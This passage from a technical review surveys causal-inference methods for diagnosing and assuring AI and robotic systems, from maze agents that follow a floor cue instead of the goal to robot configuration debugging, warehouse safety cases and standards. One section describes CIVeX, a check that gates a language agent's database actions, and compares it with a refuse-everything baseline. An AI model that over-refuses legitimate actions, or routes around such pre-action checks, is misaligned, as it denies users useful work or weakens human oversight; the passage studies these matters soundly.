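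The researchers trained agent A only on these two mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill. They then put each agent in one of the two usual mazes and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end. In separate runs they changed the floor instead. The estimates, based on 1,000 runs, were:

| Probability that the agent turns | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
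| Right, when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Left, under do(pill on the left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Right, under do(pill on the right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Left, under do(floor that usually means left) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Right, under do(floor that usually means right) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's table has grass and sand the other way round from its description of the mazes, so the last two rows here give the side instead.)

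Moving the pill from right to left raises agent A's chance of turning left only from 0.527 to 0.536, while changing the floor raises it from 0.013 to 0.996. Agent B turns according to the pill's location, not the floor. Agent A has reached the pill almost every time so far, but it would miss about half the time in mazes where the floor and pill were unrelated.

Another experiment compared an agent with internal memory to one without it. A patch of sand or grass at the entrance indicates which way to turn at the far end, and each agent can see only one tile around itself. Both agents chose the correct side in at least 97% of runs. When the researchers moved each agent to the opposite wall on the way, the agent with memory still chose correctly in 99.6% of runs, but the agent without it did so in at most 11%. The agent without memory had been keeping to the wall on the side of the reward and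 using its position to decide which way to turn.

A single intervention sometimes gives only partial evidence. In a third experiment, two agents step left or right together, and one is copying the other. Watching them leaves a 50% probability that either one is the leader. If the researchers push red left and blue goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises to 82%. If blue also goes left, it falls only to 36%, because blue would go left half the time even if it were the leader.

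All of these agents act in tiny grid worlds, and the researchers had trained them to differ in a known way. In practice, an analyst would have to suspect that the floor affects an agent's behavior before thinking to change it. Moving the pill shows that agent A ignores the pill, but not what it follows instead. Déletang and colleagues concede that identifying the misleading cue can be much harder than discovering that one exists.

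### What it means to have caused one failure

The maze results are averages over many runs. An engineer investigating a particular failure wants to know what caused it, which is a question of actual causation. The obvious test is whether the failure would have happened without the suspected cause, but this test gives the wrong answer when there were two sufficient causes. Suppose two controllers each order the same valve to open and a tank overflows. If only one order had been given, the tank would still have overflowed, so by this test neither order caused the overflow.

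The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. In plain terms, an event is an actual cause of a failure under three conditions:

1. The event and the failure both happened.
2. A different event would have prevented the failure, if necessary with some other circumstances changed too. Changing only those circumstances would not have prevented it.
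3. No smaller part of the event would meet these conditions.

To judge whether one controller's order caused the overflow, an analyst may therefore suppose that the other controller sent no order. The tank then overflows with the first order and doesn't without it, so that order is a cause. By the same reasoning, the other controller's order is also a cause.

### Repairing a learned controller

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply this definition to a learned controller without looking inside it. They treat the controller as a table that lists an output for every kind of input, and look for the entries that caused the failure. To identify those entries, they must find replacements with which the system would have succeeded, so the search also produces a repair.

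The test problem is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill in fewer than 110 steps. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first back up the left-hand hill to gain speed. A small neural network takes the car's position and speed as input and outputs how hard to push and in which direction. When the car starts from rest at the bottom of the valley, this network fails to get it to the top in time.

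The method first divides positions into 18 intervals and speeds into 14, giving 252 kinds of input, and divides the output into 20 levels. The divisions are fine enough that a table of the network's output level for each kind of input fails just as the network does. The method then tries random tables in the simulator until one gets the car up the hill in time. Finally, it moves that table's entries back towards the original ones, one level at a time, and keeps each change if the car still succeeds. The entries that still differ from the originals at the end are the diagnosis.

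Lu and colleagues found three successful tables, and the car reached the top in time with all three repairs derived from them. In the repair they describe in detail, 153 of the 252 entries differed from the original. Working back from the random table took about two and a half hours, or under an hour and a half with a faster search. Running the simulator took up almost all of that time.

The repair works, but the diagnosis is not very specific, since it identifies 61% of the controller's behaviour as the cause. It also can't be minimal, which the third condition requires. The repaired run has fewer than 110 steps, so the car uses at most 110 entries of the table. At least 43 of the 153 changed entries could therefore be restored without affecting the run. An engineer could remove these from the diagnosis by keeping only the changed entries that the successful run used.

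If the random search fails, the conclusion is much weaker. After 3,838 failures in a row, the method reports with 95% confidence that at most one table in a thousand would succeed, and Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies outside the controller. But the number of possible tables has 328 digits, so a vast number of repairs could still exist within that limit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a repair for one starting position may cause failures from others. The second limitation matters more for a safety case, because an engineer would have to test the whole repaired controller again.

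### A missing link in a robot arm

The Sheffield Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre has a digital twin of the UR10, an industrial arm with six joints, as part of a system for monitoring robots that work near people. *Reliable Counterparts* (Somers, Clark and colleagues, 2022) checked this twin with an early form of the causal testing later used on driving agents.

They drew a graph of how two neighbouring joints should behave. The path of each joint should depend on where both joints start and end, so that the arm plans its movement as a whole. They represented each path by the joint's rotation halfway through the movement. Then they ran the twin 105 times with random starting positions and targets, and estimated the effect represented by each arrow they were testing.

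| Change of 2.8 radians in | Effect on | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End rotation of joint 1 | Halfway rotation of joint 1 | −1.45 (−1.92 to −0.98) |
| Starting rotation of joint 1 | Halfway rotation of joint 2 | −0.14 (−0.62 to 0.34) |

The interval in the second row includes zero, so the test found no evidence that joint 1's starting position affects joint 2. Somers and colleagues conclude that they traced a fault to this one relationship, and that the fault is dangerous because the twin might classify a movement as safe when it would be hazardous on the real arm.

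This conclusion goes further than the data support. The test did not find evidence of an effect, but the interval allows one of up to 0.62 radians, or about 36 degrees. The paper reports 14 such intervals for different sizes of change, but they amount to one result, because the estimates are all proportional to the change and so come from a single fitted line. Passing this test requires finding an effect, so a small set of runs makes it too easy to fail, which is the reverse of the problem with the driving agents.

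No one observed the arm doing anything dangerous either, because the twin ran without a physical arm attached. The researchers could therefore easily have repeated the same movement with only the starting rotation of joint 1 changed, and checked whether joint 2 took a different path. If it didn't, they would still need to know whether another part of the system checks for collisions, because some arms are designed to plan each joint separately.

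### Which setting made the robot fail

A robot can also fail because its settings are wrong. The standard navigation software for the Robot Operating System (ROS) has more than 220 settings, such as how far to keep from obstacles. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding which settings caused a failed mission or excessive energy use, and tests it on two wheeled robots, the Husky and the smaller Turtlebot 3.

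The data came from 400 simulated missions with random settings, in which the Husky had to visit five places. Software learned a causal graph from the results, under constraints such as no setting affecting another. CARE then follows each path in the graph from a setting, through intermediate measures such as distance travelled, to the outcome, and ranks the paths by their average causal effect.

Confounding arises in the intermediate measures. In the raw data, missions in which the robot's path planner failed more often were more likely to succeed. After adjustment for obstacle cost, which reflects the obstacles along the route, they were less likely to succeed, as one would expect.

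Hossen and colleagues compared CARE with Cooperative Bug Isolation, an older debugging method based on correlations with failure. The test set had 20 faults, each with two to four true causes. Across both robots, CARE wrongly identified a setting as a cause 13 times, compared with 116 times for the older method. CARE's accuracy was 27% higher, and its F1-score, which reflects both false alarms and missed causes, was 24% higher. On the simulated Husky, CARE's accuracy was 95%, but accuracy also counts every harmless setting that the method correctly rules out, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds.

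A check on the physical Husky is more convincing because the researchers intervened on the real machine. For each of three ranks, they varied only two settings from that rank, in 50 trials. The variance in energy use was 64.4 for the highest-ranked pair, 26.6 for the middle one and 12.4 for the lowest, which confirms the order that CARE had learned in simulation. The researchers left out a rank between the highest and middle ones tested because its estimated effect was too close to its neighbours', so the trials don't show that CARE can separate settings of similar importance.

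As with the driving-test search CART, it is less certain that the causal graph explains the advantage, because the experimenters chose the settings at random. An ordinary regression on the settings might also have done well. *CURE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a similar team, includes such a comparison. CURE uses a graph learned from 1,000 simulated missions to select the most influential settings, then searches for the best values of only those settings on the robot to be tuned. The study compared this with searching all the settings and with selecting settings by ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and gave each method 200 trials.

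| Graph learned on | Robot tuned | Combined score for energy and position, relative to searching all settings | Efficiency in completing tasks, relative to searching all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Turtlebot 3 | Physical Turtlebot 3 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Simulated Husky | Physical Turtlebot 3 | 2 times | 4.6 times |

In the harder transfer, from a simulated Husky to a physical Turtlebot 3, the robot also broke the safety limit on distance from obstacles 48% less often with CURE than with the ridge regression version, and failed 28% fewer tasks. This suggests the causal graph helps. But ridge regression in its basic form fits a straight-line effect for each setting, so it can miss a setting that works best at a middle value. A more flexible method without a causal graph would have been a stronger baseline.

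### Training a car to work with its recovery system

CARE and CURE help an engineer after a failure, whereas *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) uses a causal graph during training to teach a driving policy to avoid getting stuck and to drive on properly after a rescue. In the CARLA simulator, ordinary learned policies could spend up to 70% of a run stuck. A simple rule can detect a stalled car and reverse it, but adding this rule to an already trained policy made its results worse, because the policy had never learned what to do after being reversed.

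CRRL learns a graph from driving logs, with some arrows fixed by experts. It uses the graph to estimate the risk of failure from each action and includes these estimates in the reward. The researchers compared four versions of the system on a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction, with 20 runs per version. Causal training significantly improved reward, distance and speed. The car needed no rescue in 9 of 20 roundabout runs, although with so few runs the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

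CRRL estimates P(collision | action, state) and uses it in place of P(collision | do(action), state), so hidden confounding can bias its estimate of an action's causal effect, as it can for the sepsis policies. For example, if the logged policy braked for a pedestrian who is missing from the recorded state, braking will look more dangerous than it is.

### Checking a language agent's action before it runs

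Language agents are programs in which a language model uses software tools, for example to change a database. Existing safeguards check that an instruction has the right format and that the agent has permission to give it. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) adds a check on whether the effect of carrying out the instruction can be determined from the available data.

Suppose an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to speed up searches. Past records may show that tables with an index are faster, but engineers may have added indexes mainly to tables with a certain workload. CIVeX takes a causal graph that people have already approved and looks for a valid back-door or front-door formula. In Rovai's example, adjusting for the numbers of searches and updates is enough. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower 95% bound of 2.85, so CIVeX lets the action run. If the bound were below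 zero, it would reject the action. If the effect couldn't be estimated because the graph contained a hidden common cause, CIVeX would request an experiment if the action used few resources and was reversible, and otherwise do nothing.

The main evidence comes from 1,890 synthetic tasks. In 840 of them, Rovai made the hidden confounding strong enough that harmful actions look helpful and vice versa. The score gives credit for taking helpful actions and avoiding harmful ones, weighted by the size of the effect.

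| Method | Harmful actions taken, moderate confounding | Score | Harmful actions taken, strong confounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effects | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Trusts the recorded association | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
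| Refuses everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

Under strong confounding, CIVeX without experiments did no better than refusing every action. Its whole advantage there came from randomised data, which the benchmark supplies on request but a company would have to collect by experimenting on its own systems. Under moderate confounding, trusting the records was as good as knowing the truth, so CIVeX's caution lowered its score. The two language models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

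Rovai proves that CIVeX will run a harmful action at most 5% of the time if the graph is correct and the statistical assumptions hold. CIVeX also ran no harmful actions in a test with altered graphs, where Rovai hid some measured confounders from it but marked in the graph that a hidden confounder existed. That mark made CIVeX more cautious. The test did not cover the dangerous mistake, which is a graph that omits a confounder without marking it. CIVeX would then calculate a biased estimate and approve the action with a certificate.

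One smaller check used an online shop's records for only 48 products, with a randomised comparison providing the true answers. CIVeX approved no bad recommendations, while half of those approved by a naive rule were bad. Both methods were correct on 56% of the products, so CIVeX avoided harm partly by rejecting good recommendations. Nobody has yet reported a trial on a working language agent with real tools.

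### When a cause found in simulation does not transfer

Of these studies, only CARE and CURE involved physical machines. The mazes, the mountain car, the stalled cars and most of the language-agent tasks were synthetic, and the robot arm was a model. Whether the findings of these studies would hold elsewhere depends on the kind of cause they identify.

Agent A's reliance on the floor is a property of the agent, so the finding doesn't depend on an accurate model of the world. The same software will respond in the same way to the same input, whether that input is simulated or real. The finding may still not carry over if real inputs look different, for example if a camera shows a floor that is neither quite sand nor quite grass.

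A setting's effect on energy use also depends on wheels, floors and batteries, which a simulator has to model accurately. When Hossen and colleagues moved the settings that used least energy on a simulated Turtlebot 3 to the physical one, energy consumption was 2.57 times as high. They warn that a setting can even have the opposite effect on a real robot, and attribute this to unobserved confounders that result from simplifications in the simulator. Effect modification seems a better explanation, since a setting that saves energy on a smooth simulated floor may increase energy use on carpet. A confounder would have to influence the choice of settings, which the experimenters made themselves.

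The surroundings can matter as much as the physics. CARE gives the example of the inflation radius, the distance the robot is set to keep from obstacles. This setting may have no visible effect in an open room, but if two obstacles on a real mission are closer together than the radius allows, the robot stops and fails to select a direction. An analyst who had tested only in open rooms would have ruled out the setting as a possible cause.

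CURE reduces the risk by transferring only the list of influential settings and measuring their effects again on the physical robot. Hossen and colleagues advise against reusing the whole graph, because the graphs for the two robots overlapped but each had some arrows of its own. The list can still miss a setting that matters only on the physical robot, because CURE will discard it in simulation and never test it.

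Reusing CARE's graph from the simulated Husky on the physical Turtlebot 3 reduced accuracy by 8%, precision by 4% and recall by 6%. The error in the estimated effects shrank as the researchers added data from the Turtlebot. In a safety-relevant setting, running a few dozen trials on the real machine, like the 50 per rank on the Husky, would be a modest effort to find out whether a cause found in simulation also causes the failure there. The trials should include some settings that the simulation ranked as harmless.

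## Where causal evidence fits in a safety case

Before a causal estimate can support a safety case, engineers have to decide which claim depends on it. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) sorts the evidence about learned components, which helps with this decision. Burton's causal model is a chain of faults, not a graph for calculating the effects of interventions, but several of its links are claims that engineers could test with such a graph.

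### From limited data to a hazard

The chain starts with a cause such as an incomplete specification, limited training data or a change in the environment. This leaves the trained model with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. For example, a detector that has seen few wheelchair users may not recognise them reliably. A triggering condition, such as poor light, exposes the weakness and the model gives a wrong output. If later checks don't catch the error, the learned system fails, which can lead to a hazard, such as a car that doesn't brake.

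A safety requirement in this framework consists of assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. Engineers can't check every input, so they aim to show that

P(guarantees met | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability. Its left-hand side depends on how often each situation occurs in real use, which nobody knows exactly for something as complex as driving. Burton calls the step from measured results to this claim a "leap of faith" and wants four categories of evidence to make it as small as possible:

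1. The failure rate of the learned system, measured directly.
2. The model's weaknesses, such as which conditions trigger errors and whether errors come in long runs.
3. The share of errors that checks catch during operation.
4. Design measures, such as better training data or narrower conditions of use.

Causal estimates can contribute to every category. The comparison of driverless and human crash rates belongs in the first, and the effect of occlusion on missed objects belongs in the second. For the third, an engineer needs to estimate the effect of switching on a check, and for the fourth, the effect of changing the training data.

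Burton asks for a clear correlation between the properties engineers measure and the failures that remain. Such a correlation is enough to predict failures but not to prevent them. Models that tolerate small changes to an image may fail less often only because their developers also collected better data, in which case training for tolerance alone would achieve little. Burton does call for an understanding of causes in the paper's conclusion, and expects it to come from engineering judgement and statistical correlations.

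### Are the requirements complete?

A component can meet all its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements leave something out. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, traces the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments and proposes extensions to conventional methods. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) presents one such extension in detail. It describes the environment, the context and the system's internal state in one structural causal model, and uses that model to analyse hazards and derive requirements, with examples from driving.

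Engineers model the environment because accident records list only the dangerous combinations of conditions that have already occurred. With a causal model, they can start from a harm, follow the arrows backwards and check which requirement interrupts each path. If no requirement does, the system may need a new one. This procedure can reveal missing requirements but cannot prove that none are missing, because the graph contains only what the people who built it thought of.

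A safety paper may use the word "causal" without using this kind of model. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use chains of events and fault trees to list conditions that matter to an automated parking system. They then use decision trees, which look for associations, to learn the safe limits of those conditions from simulated runs. Under one resulting rule, a car travelling above 57 km/h in heavy rain is within its limits if visibility is at most about 2,600 metres, but outside them if visibility is better. Lower visibility can hardly make the car safer, so the rule probably reflects which combinations happened to occur in the simulation.

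### A worked argument: trucks at blind corners

In a hypothetical warehouse, driverless trucks share the floor with people. A learned component watches for people approaching blind corners and slows the truck. Until now, shift supervisors have decided when to switch it on. The operator wants to keep it on permanently, and the safety case claims that this will reduce near misses at blind corners by at least 30%, to fewer than 2.5 per 1,000 passes. The limit of 2.5 is necessary because a component can halve a risk and still leave it too high.

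The records contain 100,000 passes:

| Shifts | Component on | Component off |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 120 near misses in 40,000 passes (3.0 per 1,000) | 60 in 10,000 (6.0 per 1,000) |
| Quiet | 5 in 10,000 (0.5 per 1,000) | 40 in 40,000 (1.0 per 1,000) |
| All | 125 in 50,000 (2.5 per 1,000) | 100 in 50,000 (2.0 per 1,000) |

In the bottom row, the component appears to increase near misses by 25% because supervisors used it mostly in busy shifts. Half of all passes were in busy shifts, so the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 near misses per 1,000 passes with the component on, and 3.5 with it off. The adjusted reduction is 50% (95% interval 33% to 63%), and the interval for the rate with the component on is 1.40 to 2.10.

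Both intervals satisfy the claim, but they treat near misses as independent. If near misses cluster in particular shifts, the true uncertainty is larger. A 30% increase in the variance would bring the lower end of the reduction just below 30%.

The records contain too few cases of a person stepping straight in front of a loaded truck. The operator therefore simulates 2,000 such cases, running each with the component off and again with it on. Collisions fall from 160 with it off to 40 with it on. This supports a separate claim that the component also helps in the most dangerous situations.

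The safety case then has to support the assumptions behind these numbers:

| Assumption | Support | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is right: the component doesn't affect how busy a shift is | Delivery schedules fixed in advance | Slower trucks cause queues, which make the shift busier |
| The records include every important confounder | Interviews with supervisors and a sensitivity analysis | The most careful supervisors use the component more and also keep walkways clear |
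| Positivity: each kind of shift had passes with the component on and off | The counts in the records | The component was always on during night deliveries |
| The simulator is valid for these cases | Braking tests with dummies on the warehouse floor | A loaded truck on a wet floor needs half a metre more to stop than in the simulator |
| Conditions of use stay the same | Monitoring of traffic, layout and software versions | New shelving hides people until they are closer to the truck |

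These findings would weaken the safety case to different degrees. If the component was always on at night, the operator can exclude nights from the claim or find other evidence for them. An error in the simulated braking distance would affect only the claim about people stepping out. If busy shifts rose to 80% of passes, the reduction would still be 50%, but the rate with the component on would rise to 2.5 per 1,000, so the second part of the claim would fail.

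The assumption about confounders is the weakest. By the E-value formula from the stroke case, a hidden confounder would need to be associated with both the component's use and near misses by a factor of about 2.1 to lower the estimated reduction to 30%. A factor of about 1.2 would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to 30%. Differences between supervisors could easily be that large, so the operator should record who was in charge of each shift and adjust for it.

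### Requirements for an arc detector

Siemens engineers have used a causal graph at an earlier stage, to decide what data a learned component needs. They were developing a detector for arc faults, in which current jumps across a gap in a circuit and can start a fire. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of workshops in which researchers and engineers drew the graph together.

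The load, meaning the equipment connected to the circuit, turned out to be a confounder because it affects the current as well as how likely an arc is and what it looks like. The detector can't measure the load in operation, but different loads leave different high-frequency patterns in the current. The team derived four requirements: the training data should include sensor noise, currents from varying loads, and high-frequency disturbances from switching equipment, and the model should receive the frequency spectrum of the current as an extra input.

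Heyn and colleagues tested all of these except the sensor noise. They trained a small neural network on the old or the new data, with or without the spectrum, ten times for each combination, and then tested it with a kind of load that was in neither training set. The version that used both the new data and the spectrum detected about 12 percentage points more of the arcs than the original version, but it raised false alarms in 11% of normal samples, up from 7%. Adding the spectrum without the new data made the network detect fewer arcs. A possible explanation, based on the graph, is that the spectrum is useful as a substitute for the load, and the old data contained no varying loads to learn from.

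The false alarms are a more serious problem than the paper suggests. It reports three times as many normal samples as arcs in this test. With that ratio, false alarms on 11% of normal samples would mean that at most 75% of alarms were correct, but the paper reports 96%. Most of the samples must therefore have been arcs, whereas a working installation might have one arc every ten years. Each sample covers a hundredth of a second, so with this load the new version would raise about eleven false alarms a second, and the old one about seven. Neither version could cut the power by itself without some rule such as waiting for many alarms in a row.

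It is also unclear how much the graph contributed to the improvement. The engineers already knew that changes in load can cause false alarms, and nobody designed a data set without a graph for comparison. The two sets of training data also contained different proportions of arcs, which can shift the balance between missed arcs and false alarms. The more certain benefit is that each data requirement is now justified by a particular arrow in the graph, which a reviewer can dispute.

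### Checking a classifier against causal estimates

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense, has built a tool called AI Robustness (AIR). *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) describes how AIR compares a variable's effect according to a trained classifier with causal estimates of the same effect. The tool is free and open-source, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*.

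AIR first learns a causal graph from data. Experts constrain the graph by ranking the variables so that, for instance, temperature can affect ice build-up but not the reverse. AIR then finds two sets of variables to adjust for and uses each to estimate the average causal effect with an interval. If the classifier's effect lies within both intervals, the tool reports that the classifier works as intended. If it lies outside both, the tool reports significant bias.

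In the demonstration, drones start from one of two bases and a classifier predicts whether they will obtain the images they need. The classifier's predictions suggested that the choice of base hardly mattered, but its effect lay outside both intervals. Testa advises mission planners to be wary of these predictions and to look at the region's sensitivity and the mission's urgency when they retrain the classifier.

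A classifier that doesn't match AIR's estimate may still predict well. It may be right about missions as planners now assign them but wrong about what would happen if they moved a mission to the other base, which is what they need to know when they use it to choose a base. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIR usually works from the data that trained the classifier, and a hidden confounder can bias both AIR's estimate and the classifier in the same way. AIR also treats a classifier as probably fine if it falls within only one of the two intervals, but if the intervals clearly disagree, the first thing to check is the graph.

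### One component's effect on a whole system

Developers who replace one learned component need to know how the change affects the whole system, for example how a new detector affects a vehicle's collisions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance*, propose a general method for isolating such effects. They have tested it only on computer processors, where they could measure every combination of settings and so knew the true effects.

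The first step is to list everything besides the component being tested that affects performance, and to use a statistical test to check that little variation remains unexplained. The next steps are to draw a causal graph, pick random settings for the other components, run both versions of the component under the same settings, and average the differences in performance.

The test case was hyper-threading, a feature that lets each processor core run two threads (streams of instructions) at once. On the standard benchmark, a processor was 10% slower with the feature on. Across all 36,000 combinations of feature, program, input, compiler setting and number of threads, it was 1.8% faster on average. The benchmark had used 56 threads with the feature and 28 without it, so it changed the number of threads as well as the feature. With the new method, the 99% interval contained the true value 99%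 of the time with a sample of 110 configurations. Random assignment without matched settings needed about 14,000, because differences between programs obscured the effect.

The average of 1.8% gives every number of threads equal weight. The feature made the processor 7% to 13% slower with up to 28 threads and 9% to 22% faster with 29 to 56, so an owner who never runs more than 28 threads would lose speed. In a safety case, the weights would have to come from the intended use, or the average could hide a harmful effect in the situations that matter.

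Whether the benchmark was wrong also depends on the question being asked. If owners who switch the feature on also run more threads, the extra threads are part of its effect, and those owners would experience the 10% loss. The same choice arose with the empty robotaxis.

### What the standards ask for

Road-vehicle standards already require evidence about causes in a broad sense. ISO 21448, the standard on triggering conditions, requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal and validation targets that show whether a system meets them. It doesn't seem to require engineers to separate a condition's effect from the effects of whatever accompanies it, so a manufacturer could probably comply using only observed error rates.

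ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument that covers the data, the model and its monitoring in use. While the specification was still a draft, Burton urged that it refer to a causal model of the kind described above, which traces the chain from cause to failure.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. It also requires indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. In the warehouse, the share of passes in busy shifts would be a sensible indicator, because the claimed rate depends on it.

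Guidance for medical devices comes closest to causal inference. In 2021, American, Canadian and British regulators published principles of good machine learning practice, which include considering potential confounding factors when testing a device. The principles don't prescribe a way to deal with these factors.

None of these documents seems to require a causal graph or an estimate under do(x). A developer can submit such evidence under any of them, but has to persuade the assessor that the method is sound, and the assessor may never have seen it before.

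### Disagreement and false precision

Critics can object that experts disagree about graphs, so the result depends on whose graph the analyst uses. In the warehouse example, an engineer who believes that supervisors switch the component on during busy shifts will adjust for how busy the shift is and find a 50% reduction. A colleague who believes that the component causes the queues, and that supervisors switch it on more or less at random, will not adjust and will find a 25% increase.

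Heyn and colleagues recommend that experts work in groups, because individuals can be overconfident and tend to favour the first plausible explanation. If the group can't agree, it should draw several graphs and test which fit the data. Some graphs will pass the same tests, so the safety case should also report the estimate under each graph that passes. If the claim holds under all of these graphs, the experts don't need to resolve their disagreement. If it fails under some, as in the warehouse, the engineers at least know which experiment to run. They could toss a coin before each shift to decide whether the component is on. This would add little risk to people because supervisors already leave it off half the time.

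A second objection is that weak assumptions can go unnoticed behind a precise number. In *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, D'Souza and Cheng (2026) use a simulated pump to illustrate causal methods for nuclear and similar risk assessments. In the simulated data, the system fails with probability 0.4195 when the pump has failed and 0.0513 when it is working. They point out that harsh operating conditions make both pump failure and system failure more likely, so the difference between these probabilities overstates the pump's effect.

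But the fault tree they draw for the same system doesn't fit these figures. In the tree, a pump failure always makes the system fail, so the first probability should be 1. Harsh conditions also always make the pump fail, which violates positivity. Reporting the figures to four decimal places doesn't reveal these problems. D'Souza and Cheng want experts to review causal estimates before they go into a risk model, and that review should compare the graph, the tree and the data with one another.

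Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Software Engineering*, propose routinely trying to refute causal claims. An analyst can replace the real change with a placebo that should have no effect, try other reasonable adjustment sets, and check whether the estimate is stable across software releases. They also want engineers to keep the assumptions under version control, like code, and to log whatever else changed at the same time as the intervention. They would rather have a method report that the data can't support a claim than produce a confident but fragile answer.

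Defenders can add that leaving out the number doesn't remove the assumptions. If a safety case reports only a fall in near misses after the operator introduced the component, it still depends on the assumption that nothing else changed, but reviewers have less to dispute. This reply is sound, though reviewers under time pressure may still remember the 50% and forget the table of assumptions. Including the weakest assumption in the claim itself would help, for example "the reduction is at least 30%, provided that differences between supervisors don't explain it".

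Even a well-supported estimate does not complete a safety case. The assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. The warehouse estimate shows that the component reduces near misses, but not how it recognises people. If it relies on their reflective vests, a visitor without one may be in danger. The operator would need to experiment on the component itself to find out whether it does.
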